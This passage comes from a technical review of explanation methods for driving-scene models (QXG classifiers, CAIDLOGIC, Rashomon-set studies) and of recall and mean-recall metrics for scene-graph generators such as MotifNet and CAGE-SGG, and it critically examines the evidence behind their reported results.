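| Steering left | 92.5% | 100% | 23.7% | 0.9% |

Precision is exactly 100% for all four one-class methods on all five actions, and it stays at 100% when the researchers train on one city and test on the other. The likely reason is that each test set contained only chains from the action in question. Precision is

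$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false positives}},$$

and without negative cases there can be no false positives. A classifier that accepted every chain would then score 100% on both measures. The paper doesn't state that the test sets were built this way, but it refers to "the single positive class" and describes no negative test cases.

The shorter paper instead reports that precision and recall are identical and attributes this to the one-class set-up. But with only positive cases, they would be identical only if both were 100%, so this explanation doesn't settle how either paper calculated its scores.

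If the inference is right, one-class recall measures only how often a classifier accepts chains similar to its training data. One method, Elliptic Envelope, accepted between 88% and 92% of chains for every action. The researchers say they used the standard scikit-learn configuration, in which this method treats 10% of its training data as outliers. An acceptance rate close to 90% may therefore reflect that setting more than anything about driving.

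The same doubt applies to the tests across cities. Although traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, the isolation forest accepted 86% to 91% of chains from the other city. Belmecheri and colleagues take this as a sign that the graphs transfer well, but it could equally mean that the classifier accepts most traffic of any kind. Finding out would require giving the "stop" classifier chains from accelerating cars and counting how many it accepted.

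The multi-class experiment is closer to such a test, and the results are poor. With five actions, random guessing gives a recall of 20%, and the random forest reached between 22.0% and 39.3%. Belmecheri and colleagues blame noise, such as stationary traffic that appears during every action. This is plausible, because all the chains in a scene get the same label. But the same noise affects the one-class classifiers, and a test without negative cases can't reveal it.

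The examples also raise the question of whether a good explanation should be typical or unusual. According to the method description, pairs with high scores fit the observed action and therefore explain it, but the pairs highlighted in the nuScenes examples deviate from the classifier's predictions. When the ego car accelerates, the system highlights two pedestrians standing very close to it, and when the ego car stops, it highlights two parked cars that are unusually close to each other. An alert about either pair might be useful, but neither is obviously a reason for what the car did.

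Other examples are more convincing. In the shorter paper, the ego car stops at an intersection in a car park, and the system highlights an approaching car among many other objects. The longer paper describes two invented scenarios, one with a pedestrian on a crossing and one with a child moving towards the road. In both, the isolation forest attributes the stop to the pedestrians' behaviour. These examples are too few to measure how often the system is right.

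### Using the whole graph to find relevant objects

Scoring each pair separately ignores the rest of the scene. For example, a pedestrian at the roadside may be irrelevant if a stationary lorry already blocks the ego car's path. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate scores with a graph neural network that processes all the pairs together.

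Belmecheri and colleagues also used better labels from DriveLM, which adds human annotations to nuScenes, including which objects are relevant to driving. They took the frames with a relevant object, which gave 2,465 graphs. The network classifies each object as relevant or not, so it no longer has to learn from an action label that applies to every pair.

The nodes contain only the type of object, such as truck or pedestrian, and the edges contain distance, trajectory and rectangle relations. After two rounds of updates, the network joins three vectors for each object $j$,

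$$v_j = [\,x_0 \,\|\, e_{0j} \,\|\, x_j\,],$$

where $x_0$ represents the ego car, $e_{0j}$ the relations between the two and $x_j$ the object. A final classifier predicts from $v_j$ whether the object is relevant. By then, $x_0$ and $x_j$ also contain information about other objects.

The table compares the network with two methods that score each pair separately. The last row shows the same network trained with an ordinary loss function, which weights all errors equally.

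| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 87.11% | 17.58% | 63.19% | 27.28% |
| Random forest | 70.79% | 8.83% | 71.90% | 15.72% |
| AdaBoost | 71.86% | 9.44% | 74.69% | 16.76% |
| Graph network, ordinary loss | 96.22% | 52.18% | 6.66% | 11.66% |

The model with the highest accuracy misses more than 93% of relevant objects. Accuracy is misleading here because relevant objects are rare. The reported scores imply that they make up about 3.8% of all objects, so a program that marked every object as irrelevant would be about 96.2% accurate.

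Out of 1,000 objects, about 38 are relevant. At these scores, the graph network marks about 137 objects as relevant, of which 24 are, and misses 14. The random forest marks about 309, of which 27 are relevant, and misses 11. The graph network therefore produces a much shorter list but misses a few more relevant objects, and most of the objects on its list are still irrelevant.

To avoid the behaviour in the last row, Belmecheri and colleagues trained the main model with a combination of two loss functions that give more weight to the few relevant objects. They claim improvements over the baselines on all measures, but the model's recall was 63.19%, lower than the baselines' 71.90% and 74.69%. The best evidence for the graph network is its AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.713 and 0.732 for the other methods. AUC measures how well a model ranks relevant objects above irrelevant ones, so it doesn't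 depend on how many objects the model marks.

The improvement may not come only from using the whole graph, because the baselines are also different types of model and the paper describes the special loss functions only for the network. A comparison with a neural network that used the same loss but scored each pair separately would isolate the effect of context. There may also be some leakage between training and testing, because the 2,465 graphs come from at most 850 scenes and the paper doesn't specify whether graphs from the same scene were always kept on the same side of the split.

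Using context makes the explanation less transparent. With separate scoring, a score depends only on the relation chain that the user sees, whereas in the graph network, a pedestrian's score may depend on a lorry that the explanation doesn't mention. Belmecheri and colleagues acknowledge that the network's layers remain "somewhat opaque". The DriveLM labels record what people considered relevant, so the scores measure plausibility.

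### Causes that can be true, false, both or unknown

Another weakness of ranking is that some pair always comes first, even if the car stopped for something outside the graph. *Automatic Cause Determination in Road Scene Understanding* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) presents CAIDLOGIC, a system that can report that the cause is unknown. It replaces the classifier with written rules and uses Belnap's four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, both (the evidence conflicts) or neither (there is no evidence).

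The system currently explains only one action, the ego car not moving. Possible causes include a pedestrian on the road, a stopped vehicle in front, a static object and a stop sign. For each object, every possible cause starts as "neither". The system then searches the previous frames for patterns that match a cause, and uses the following operator, called *gullibility*, to combine what it finds.

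| Existing value | New: true | New: false | New: both | New: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True** | true | both | both | true |
| **False** | both | false | both | false |
| **Both** | both | both | both | both |
| **Neither** | true | false | both | neither |

If one frame supports a pedestrian as the cause, the value changes from "neither" to "true". If another frame then contradicts it, the value becomes "both". A simple ranking would give only a single score, which would not show this conflict.

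Belmecheri and colleagues considered a stricter operator called *consensus*, but rejected it because they thought it would often overstate the uncertainty. In their algorithm it would always do so, because every cause starts with the value "neither", and under consensus "neither" combined with anything gives "neither". The system could therefore never identify a cause.

Gullibility has the opposite weakness, since one matching frame makes a cause "true" if no other frame contradicts it. In one scene, the system labels a car a true cause because it was stopped in front of the ego car in a single frame.

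In a test on ten randomly chosen nuScenes scenes, CAIDLOGIC looked back ten frames, or about five seconds. In three scenes, it found only stopped vehicles and marked them as true causes. In a fourth, it found two stopped cars and a barrier very close to the ego car, and marked the cars "true" and the barrier "both". In a fifth, the only candidate was a traffic cone, which it also marked "both". It found no cause in the other five.

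These results matched the researchers' own answers in every scene, but the researchers had identified the causes by hand from the same graphs. The agreement therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but doesn't show that it found why the car had stopped. According to the longer 2024 paper, QXGs leave out traffic lights and road signs, among other things, so a car waiting at a red light could easily have no cause in the graph. Belmecheri and colleagues call their set of causes for this action complete, which is hard to reconcile with the program finding no cause in half of the scenes.

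"No cause found" is still a better answer in those scenes than naming the highest-ranked object. The rules are also readable, and the same graph always produces the same answer, so a person can trace any stated cause to particular frames. Testing whether the causes are correct would require stops whose reasons are known independently, such as those of a simulated car whose planning software records why it braked.

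## Equally accurate driving models that give different reasons

Several of the researchers who developed QXGs tested whether an explanation depends on which model produces it. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, a 2025 study of driving scenes, they trained many models on the same kind of graph, kept those that performed about equally well and compared the features behind their answers.

The *Rashomon effect* occurs when models that perform equally well on a task rely on different evidence. According to *Can we Agree?* (2023), the name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, which portrays one crime from four perspectives, and the statistician Leo Breiman brought it into machine learning in 2001. The two horse classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared are a small example, since both did well but only one relied on the source tag. The effect matters for explanation because developers usually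 deploy a single model. If they trained it again from a different random start, it might be just as accurate but give a different reason for the same decision to stop.

### Two pools of models

A *Rashomon set* contains all the models that perform almost as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) < L(\tilde{f}) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $L(f)$ is the average error of model $f$ on validation data, $\tilde{f}$ is the reference model and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. In practice, the researchers admitted every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's validation performance.

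The study used 2,131 five-frame scenes from nuScenes in which DriveLM's annotators had marked the relevant objects. The models had to distinguish twelve actions of the ego car, each combining one of three directions with one of four speeds, from driving fast to not moving. The graphs recorded distance, trajectory and rectangle relations.

The pair-based models use gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Each model scores the ego car paired with one other object at a time, and the object with the highest score for the observed action becomes the explanation. The researchers trained 100 of these models on different random samples of the data and features. All 100 performed within 2% of one another, so the Rashomon set included them all.

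The graph networks predict the car's action from the whole scene. Attribution for the action the car took then identifies an object. Of 116 networks, 32 were good enough to be included in the set.

The researchers ranked the features for the chosen object using SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much a feature changes the model's output when added to different combinations of the other features. The pair-based models had 42 features and the graph networks 45, because the two approaches encode object types and rectangle relations differently.

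The study reports how the models performed relative to one another, but not how accurate any of them was. This is a significant gap, because some of the earlier QXG classifiers that chose among several actions did little better than guessing. The models in this study could all be similarly inaccurate, and if they haven't learned why cars stop, there is little reason to expect their explanations to match.

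### Kendall's W and Fleiss' kappa

*Kendall's W* measures how closely several rankings agree. Suppose three models rank three features of a pedestrian, with 1 for the most important.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trajectory | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Rectangle relation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

If the models agreed completely, the sums would be 3, 6 and 9. If their preferences cancelled out, every sum would be 6. W compares the actual spread of the sums with the widest possible spread:

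$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features and $S$ adds up the squared differences between each sum and the average sum. Here $S = (4-6)^2 + (6-6)^2 + (8-6)^2 = 8$, so $W = 96/216 = 0.44$.

W runs from 0 to 1, and random rankings average $1/m$. For three models that average is 0.33, so 0.44 is weak agreement. A single model always scores 1 because there is no other ranking to disagree with.

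*Fleiss' kappa* measures how much models agree on which features belong in the top $k$, regardless of order. Each model sorts its features into two groups, "top $k$" and "the rest". For each feature, we compute the share of model pairs that put it in the same group. We then average these shares over all features and rescale the result so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

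The kappa score depends on the definition of chance agreement. Fleiss' original version accounts for how rarely models use the "top" group. *Rashomon in the Streets* instead describes a uniform distribution, which treats both groups as equally likely and so inflates the score for small $k$. If 100 models each picked one of 42 features at random as the most important, they would still agree that nearly all the features were not the most important, and kappa would be about 0.91. Random picks would score 0.58 for the top five features and almost 0 for the top twenty.

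### What the rankings had in common

The table gives Kendall's W across the scenes. "Correct" means that a model picked an object that annotators had labelled as relevant, not that it predicted the right action.

| Models and predictions | Lowest W | Mean W | Highest W | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-based models, all predictions | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Pair-based models, correct only | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
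| Graph networks, all predictions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Graph networks, correct only | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The pair-based models agree moderately with one another, while the graph networks hardly agree at all. The graph networks' agreement score is 0.07, and random rankings from 32 models would average 0.03. A score of 0.07 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.04 between the rankings of two graph networks, compared with 0.31 for two pair-based models.

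The researchers take the higher scores for correct predictions as a sign of more consistent reasoning. This is plausible for the pair-based models. But each model ranks the features of the object it picked, and correct models will more often have picked the same object. Ranking the features of the same object could raise their agreement even if their reasoning is no more similar.

The doubling of agreement among graph networks, from 0.07 to 0.14, may not be real. Removing the incorrect models leaves fewer rankings per scene, and the average agreement among random rankings rises as their number falls. Seven random rankings would average 0.14. The researchers interpret the highest value, 1.00, as perfect agreement in some scenes. Several networks are very unlikely to rank 45 features in exactly the same order, but any scene with only one correct network would score 1.00 automatically. The study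 doesn't report how many networks were correct in each scene, so this explanation remains a guess.

Agreement on the top features also suggests that reasoning does not become more consistent when predictions are correct. For graph networks, kappa was consistently lower among correct predictions than among all predictions.

Except on the single top feature, pair-based models agreed with each other on which features were most important much more than graph networks did, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. The researchers call the agreement on top features reassuring. If they calculated chance agreement as they describe, the high values for the first few features are weak evidence, because random picks would also score well. The gap between the two types of model is more reliable, because random picks from 42 and 45 features would score nearly the same.

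### Interchangeable evidence and spare capacity

The researchers propose two causes for the disagreement. One is that scenes contain interchangeable evidence, which they call symmetries in the data. If a person is on the crossing and a ball is rolling into the road, either is a good reason to stop, so a model can learn to rely on one and neglect the other.

*Zorro* (2021) found something similar within single graph networks that classify nodes. For about half of the 300 nodes examined, the method found between two and ten explanations that shared no elements, each enough to preserve the network's decision to the required degree. Ranking one of these explanations first makes the others look unimportant, even though the ranking isn't wrong.

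The other proposed cause is spare capacity. A developer fixes the size of a neural network before training, and a network larger than the task requires can reach the same answer in many ways. Boosted trees are less prone to this if training stops once more trees no longer help. Spare capacity would explain why the graph networks disagreed more, and it is also compatible with the networks using accidental correlations that differ between them.

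The data can't separate these causes. DriveLM's labels identify relevant objects, but not which of an object's relations made it relevant, so nobody can check whether two different rankings are both acceptable. The researchers also didn't remove evidence from scenes to see which models changed their answers. The two pools differ in several ways, including the type of model, its capacity, its access to the rest of the scene and the encoding of its features. Training the same graph network in several sizes would test the effect of capacity. The researchers suggest, in general terms, removing evidence in future work, and removing the ball from the scene with the pedestrian would test whether the evidence is interchangeable. The causes may also work together, because spare capacity leads to different reasons only if the data support more than one.

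Overlap between features is another likely and more mundane cause, though the study doesn't test it. QXG features overlap from frame to frame as well as between calculi. A pedestrian who is "close" in the fourth frame is usually "close" in the fifth. Suppose one model uses the distance in the fourth frame and another uses the distance in the fifth. They would make the same prediction whenever the two labels match, and most people would say they had the same reason. SHAP could still rank a different feature first for each model, and both measures would count this as a disagreement. Adding up importance within each type of relation (distance, trajectory and rectangle) before ranking would show how much disagreement remains.

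W also gives every position in the ranking equal weight. If 30 of the 42 features barely affect a prediction, their order is mostly noise, which can lower W even when all the models rely on the same few features.

### Different reasons or an unstable method

These results could suggest that the models have different reasons, meaning that they respond to different evidence in the same scene. They could also suggest that the attribution method is unstable, meaning that its ranking changes substantially even when the model and the scene stay the same. This can happen, for example, when the method estimates contributions from random samples.

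*Rashomon in the Streets* shows that a feature ranking from one of these models is a poor guide to the ranking from another model that performs just as well. This gives some support to the claim that the models have different reasons, because the researchers varied the models and kept the ranking method constant. It doesn't prove the claim, since some of the variation could come from SHAP. The study also doesn't show that SHAP is unstable, because the researchers didn't repeat the attribution on an unchanged model or compare it with another method. They leave the sensitivity of explanations for future work.

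The results of *Rashomon in the Streets* fit poorly with its abstract, which suggests that ambiguity is "an inherent property of the problem, not just a modeling artifact". If the ambiguity came mainly from the driving scenes, both types of model should show it to a similar degree, but the pair-based models agreed with each other far more. The abstract also mentions agreement between the two types, but the results cover only agreement within each.

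In an earlier study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller, Toborek and colleagues trained models from different starting points until they gave identical outputs on the dataset. The models' explanations still differed significantly. Pairs of attribution methods also disagreed when applied to the same model, so explanations can disagree even when only one model is involved. No pair consistently disagreed most across all datasets and measures.

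### Follow-up work in 2026

No later study appears to have repeated the driving experiment, but three of its five researchers returned to the question using tabular data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. They then tested whether the explanations matched the models' behaviour. If SHAP ranks income as the top feature for one model and location for another, changing income should affect the first model more, and changing location should affect the second more.

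Under SHAP, two models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. When they did, their behaviour didn't differ as expected in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wine, close to the rates for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are "often artifacts of explainer behavior rather than model behavior". This weakens the case that the driving models had different reasons, but doesn't overturn it. The datasets had only 8 and 11 features, the test used 50 inputs from each, and no neural network was accurate enough to enter either Rashomon set. Changing one feature at a time can also produce unrealistic inputs.

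A second attribution method, LIME, named the same top feature for nearly every model. Spieker and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may hide real differences between the models. Neither agreement nor disagreement between explanations therefore proves whether models share the same reasons.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks. The networks in each pool differed only in their initial weights, in the order of the training data, or in which units were temporarily switched off during training. The researchers compared only networks that gave the same answer to the same input. For tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top features the most. For images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effect.

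This suggests another reason for the gap in the driving study. The graph networks started from different random weights, whereas boosted trees have no initial weights to vary. Apicella and colleagues also caution that low overlap doesn't prove that models use different mechanisms, and they found that attributions varied between attribution methods as well as between models.

The most useful check is to change the conditions and compare how the models behave. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined decision-making systems that behaved identically in their original environment but had different attributions. Their behaviour diverged when the environment changed, which is evidence that they differed internally. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) sets a matching standard for explanations, which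 should differ if and only if the models use different mechanisms. A suitable test for driving models would be to edit the graph. If one model supposedly stops for the pedestrian and another for the ball, deleting the pedestrian should affect the first model's answer more.

### Explaining one model or the whole pool

*Rashomon in the Streets* recommends treating disagreement between models as a measure of uncertainty instead of trying to eliminate it. It also suggests looking for a "consensus explanation" made of the features that good models most consistently rely on. Such an explanation could be useful for learning about traffic, since a feature that matters to 90 models out of 100 is less likely to be an accident of training. Apicella and colleagues similarly advise reporting, with any combined explanation, how much the individual models differ.

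But a consensus explanation describes the pool of models and may be wrong about the one that controls a car. If 99 models rely on the pedestrian and the deployed model relies on a parked van, the consensus explanation is plausible but unfaithful to the deployed model. The researchers also suggest using people's relevance labels to train models to give more stable explanations. This would probably make the explanations more plausible, but researchers would still need to test the model's behaviour to find out whether its reasons had changed too.

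## Missing, vague and invented relationships in scene graphs

Each edge in a scene graph is a claim about the scene, and a false edge can make even a faithful explanation false. For example, the household system by Zhuo and colleagues labelled a hand near a bowl as "holding" it. Many such errors come from the training labels. Annotators leave out most true relationships and often use vague words for the rest, and generators trained on these labels learn to guess.

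### How relationships went missing from Visual Genome

Krishna and colleagues first asked crowd workers to build scene graphs directly, but the workers mostly supplied easy relationships, such as a man wearing a shirt, so the researchers asked for written descriptions first. Each worker drew three boxes on a photograph and described what was in them. The next worker saw some of the earlier descriptions and had to add new ones, until the photograph had 50. A program rejected any description too similar to an earlier one. Other workers then turned the descriptions into triples, such as (woman, in, shorts) and (woman, behind, man) for "woman in shorts is standing behind the man".

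A relationship therefore enters the graph only if somebody mentions it. The man in this example is also in front of the woman, but the graph has no triple for that. A photograph with the average 21 objects has 420 ordered pairs of objects, and its 18 relationships cover at most about 4% of them. Many of the other pairs have no relationship worth naming, but nearly all have some relative position.

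Checking the labels removed false triples but couldn't add missing ones. Three workers voted on each relationship, and it stayed in the dataset if at least two judged it correct.

Missing labels also affect the generators trained on the dataset. *Neural Motifs* (Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues, 2017) trained its generator with three unlabelled pairs for every labelled relationship, as examples of "no relationship". Some of those pairs must have had a relationship that the annotators missed. The paper also found that 91% of labelled relationships join objects whose boxes overlap. When its generator has to find the objects itself, it treats all pairs with separate boxes as unrelated, so it cannot detect that a girl is looking at a kite high above her.

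### Vague predicates and several correct labels

Workers chose their own words, which produced about 37,000 different predicates. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 92% of these predicates occur no more than ten times. Researchers usually use a version of the dataset called VG150, which keeps only the 150 most frequent object categories and the 50 most frequent predicates.

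Even among these 50, a few predicates dominate. Zellers and colleagues classed half of all labelled relationships as geometric, such as "above" and "behind", and 40.9% as possessive, such as "has" and "wearing". Only 8.7% describe activities, such as "carrying" and "eating", although nearly half of the 50 predicates do. Tang and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to real-world frequency, since people carry bags more often than dogs do, and partly to the annotators. It takes less effort to label a person "beside" a table than "eating on" it, and people tend to write "person on bike" even when the person is riding it.

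A vague predicate is usually true, but it may omit what matters. The triple (person, on, horse) fits both a jockey in a race and a child sitting on a stationary pony. If a classifier labels a photograph "horse riding", "on" is a much weaker reason for that label than "riding".

Several predicates can also fit the same pair of objects. A rider is "on" the horse, "above" it and "riding" it. A wheel and a bike can be labelled (wheel, on, bike) or (bike, has, wheel), and the VG150 vocabulary contains both "wearing" and "wears". But only 5% of labelled pairs have more than one label, so a generator can predict a correct predicate that doesn't match the annotator's.

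### Recall and mean recall

Researchers test generators at several levels of difficulty. In *predicate classification*, the generator receives the correct boxes and object names and has to supply only the predicates. In *scene graph detection*, it receives only the image.

The usual score is *recall at K* (R@K), the share of labelled triples that appear among the generator's $K$ most confident predictions for an image:

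$$R@K = \frac{\text{labelled triples among the top } K}{\text{all labelled triples}}.$$

A predicted triple counts as correct only if both object names and the predicate match the label and each predicted box overlaps the labelled box enough. Researchers use recall instead of precision because a prediction missing from the labels may still be true. However, recall does not directly penalise false relationships. If an image has 18 labelled triples and a generator's top 100 predictions include them all, its R@100 is 100%, even if the other 82 are invented.

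The standard test allows one predicate per ordered pair of objects. When Zellers and colleagues removed this limit, R@50 for their MotifNet generator rose from 65.2% to 81.1% in predicate classification. In some of its apparent errors, then, MotifNet had ranked the annotator's predicate below another one. The other predicate may have been equally correct, but the higher score doesn't prove this, because removing the limit also allows more than one guess per pair.

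*Mean recall at K* (mR@K) gives rare predicates the same weight as common ones. It computes recall separately for each predicate $p$ in the vocabulary $P$ and averages the results:

$$mR@K = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} R_p@K.$$

Suppose a test set has 100 labelled triples and five predicates. One model always outputs "on", while another uses all five predicates. If $K$ is large enough to include a prediction for every labelled pair, the scores might be as follows.

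| Predicate | Labelled triples | Found by "on" model | Found by varied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| near | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| holding | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| riding | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| lying on | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Recall** | | **70%** | **55%** |
| **Mean recall** | | **20%** | **63%** |

The "on" model has the higher recall, although its graphs show only which objects it has linked. With 50 predicates, the "on" model's mean recall could not exceed 2%. But mean recall can depend heavily on a few examples. If the varied model found one more "lying on", its mean recall would rise by ten percentage points, whereas one more "on" would add only 0.3 points.

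### Guessing from object names

Zellers and colleagues measured how well the names of two objects predict their relationship without the image. The most frequent predicate for a pair of names was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time.

They turned this into a frequency baseline. A detector names the objects, and the baseline ranks predicates by how often each one linked objects with those names in the training data. For a person and a horse, it might rank "riding" first whatever the person is doing. The stronger version also requires the two boxes to overlap, but otherwise doesn't use the image to choose a predicate.

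In predicate classification, this version had an R@50 of 60.6%. The neural network by Xu and colleagues, rebuilt with a better detector, reached 59.3%, and MotifNet reached 65.2%. In scene graph detection, the baseline's R@100 was 30.1% and MotifNet's was 30.3%.

MotifNet compares even less favourably with the frequency baseline on the mean recalls that Tang and colleagues list. In predicate classification, its mR@100 was 15.3%, against 16.0% for the baseline. At smaller values of $K$, MotifNet was slightly ahead, so the image does help it rank its most confident predictions.

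These results matter for explanation because a relationship that a generator guesses from two object names is no better evidence than the names alone.

### Subtracting the guess

Tang and colleagues tried to remove the guess from generators that had already been trained. Their method computes the predicate scores twice, once normally and once after replacing the visual features of both objects with an average from the training data. The object names and the surrounding image stay the same, so the second set of scores represents what the generator would predict from context. The method then subtracts it:

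$$y^{\dagger} = y(x, z) - y(\bar{x}, z),$$

where $x$ stands for the objects' visual features, $\bar{x}$ for the average features and $z$ for the object names.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog standing on a surfboard, and the generator gives these scores.

| Predicate | Normal score | Score with average features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| standing on | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
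| sitting on | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The model normally chooses "on", which scores almost as highly without the objects' features. Subtracting the scores computed without those features changes the choice to "standing on", the predicate whose score increases most with the dog's actual appearance.

In predicate classification with a version of MotifNet, subtraction raised mR@100 from 15.8% to 29.1% but lowered R@100 from 67.9% to 51.4%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop in R@100 partly to annotators, who often wrote "on" where the method predicted a more specific word. But the method is also biased towards actions. In one photograph, it predicted "holding" for a pole and a sign, where the original "on" was more natural.

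A better test uses triples that never occurred in training, such as an unusual combination of two common objects. Recall at 100 on these triples rose from 14.5% to 18.2%, so the generator still missed most of them, even when given the correct boxes and names. An older remedy, which gives rare predicates more weight during training, raised mean recall to 21.9% but reduced recall on unseen triples to 0.9%. Higher mean recall therefore doesn't show that a generator recognises relationships better.

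Scores have improved since 2020. The most recent VG150 results cited here come from *CAGE-SGG* (Guang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compares its system with earlier ones, including Pix2Graphs, a 2024 generator based on a vision-language model. The table gives R@100 followed by mR@100.

| Generator | Predicate classification | Scene graph detection |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline (2017) | 62.2% / 16.0% | 30.1% / 7.1% |
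| MotifNet (2017) | 67.1% / 15.3% | 30.3% / 6.6% |
| MotifNet, rebuilt (2020) | 67.9% / 15.8% | 36.9% / 6.8% |
| The same with subtraction (2020) | 51.4% / 29.1% | 20.3% / 9.8% |
| Pix2Graphs (2024) | 72.8% / 26.5% | 36.8% / 14.9% |
| CAGE-SGG (2026) | 75.1% / 30.3% | 39.1% / 17.4% |

In predicate classification, CAGE-SGG's mean recall is only slightly higher than what subtraction achieved in 2020, but it avoids the drop in ordinary recall that subtraction caused. In scene graph detection, mean recall is still low. At $K = 50$, it was 14.2% for VL-IRM, a 2025 system, and 15.9% for CAGE-SGG.

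### Relationships invented by vision-language models

Generators built on vision-language models can use phrases outside a fixed list, such as "leaning against" or "partially covering". This reduces vagueness but makes guesses harder to recognise. These models have learned from large amounts of text which relationships are common, so they may output (cup, on, table) for a cup that someone is holding above the table. A specific phrase is also more convincing than "near", even if nothing in the image supports it.

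CAGE-SGG, published in April 2026, checks each proposed relationship by removing the visual evidence for it. If (cup, on, table) depends on the image, its score should fall when the system disrupts the visual signs that the table supports the cup. If the score barely changes, the relationship was probably inferred from how cups and tables are usually arranged.

The system first compares each pair of objects with a large collection of phrases and keeps the ten best matches. It then estimates which types of evidence each phrase depends on: support, contact, containment, depth, proximity, part, motion, state or function. "Resting on", for example, depends on support and contact, so the system can check the phrase even if it never appeared in training.

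Next, the system scores the relationship three times. The first score, $s$, uses the original image. The second, $s^-$, uses a version without the necessary evidence, for example with the contact region erased or the relative heights changed. The third, $s^0$, uses a version with an irrelevant change, such as a new background. The system often edits the network's internal features instead of the image itself, which is faster. It combines the scores as follows:

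$$q = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,s - s^-}\big) - \lambda_{\text{inv}}\,|s - s^0|, \qquad \hat{s} = s + \lambda_{\text{cf}}\, q.$$

The first term of $q$ rewards a large fall when the evidence disappears, and the second penalises any reaction to the irrelevant change. The two $\lambda$ values weight these terms. If both are 1 and someone is holding a cup above a table, two candidate predicates might receive these scores.

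| Predicate | $s$ | $s^-$ | $s^0$ | $q$ | $\hat{s}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
| above | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.48 | 5.48 |

The check moves "above" ahead of "on". But the original score remains part of the total, so a guess with a high enough original score can still rank first. If "on" had started at 5.0 and changed by the same amounts, it would have finished at 5.70 and stayed ahead.

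The check also tests whether a prediction depends on the image, not whether it is true. Suppose a hand passes in front of a distant cup and the generator labels this "holding". Separating the hand from the cup would lower the score, so the false relationship would pass the check.

### What the CAGE-SGG tests measured

Guang and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar predicates by training it on 35 frequent predicates and holding out 15 rarer ones. Mean recall at 50 on the held-out predicates was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for VL-IRM. When they added the system's components one at a time, the removal check raised this score the most, from 13.6% to 16.5%.

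CAGE-SGG also reports a "hallucination rate" of 12.8%, compared with 20.7% for VL-IRM and 28.6% for MotifNet. This is the share of confident predictions that fail a removal check, not the share that people judged false. A false "holding" prediction would not count as a hallucination if removing the hand affected it. CAGE-SGG has an advantage on this measure because it uses the same type of check to choose its predictions.

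A more independent test used common pairs of objects in uncommon relationships, such as a person and a horse when the person isn't riding. CAGE-SGG chose the right relationship 63.8% of the time, VL-IRM 54.1% and MotifNet 41.7%. This is the best evidence that CAGE-SGG relies less on guessing, although it was still wrong in more than a third of cases.

Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. For the three newest systems, recall on held-out predicates is identical in this test and the main test, so the figures may have been copied instead of measured on the harder images. The paper's text also gives CAGE-SGG's lead over two earlier systems in scene graph detection as 2.7 and 2.1 points, but the scores in the results table differ by 3.3 and 2.7. Asking people to judge a sample of the accepted and rejected relationships would provide firmer evidence.

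### Automatic labels for 636,000 videos

Another approach is to replace the human annotators. In *Synthetic Visual Genome 2*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) used a series of models to label about 636,000 videos with 6.6 million objects, 52 million attributes and 6.7 million relationships. The dataset has seven types of predicates, compared with three groups in Action Genome. The examples below are illustrative.

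| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | position | cup inside cupboard |
| Functional | contact and manipulation | hand gripping cup |
| Stateful | lasting attachment or carrying | woman wearing backpack |
| Motion | relative movement | dog running towards ball |
| Social | interaction between people or animals | man greeting woman |
| Attentional | direction of gaze or camera focus | girl watching dog |
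| Event-level | longer, goal-directed activity | man repairing bicycle |

First, a model called SAM 2 outlines objects and tracks them from frame to frame. Because SAM 2 doesn't detect new objects by itself, the system checks for areas without an outline and starts a new track when something appears there. It then processes the video again to track every object from its first appearance. Another model describes each tracked object, and a language model extracts a name and attributes from the description. A separate check removes names that a newer segmentation model does not support.

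GPT-5 then receives a sample of frames with each object's name, identity and box, and lists the relationships between the objects. Gao and colleagues ask for spatial and non-spatial relationships separately, because spatial ones would otherwise dominate. They also tell GPT-5 to leave out trivial positions such as "left of", which a program can compute from the outlines.

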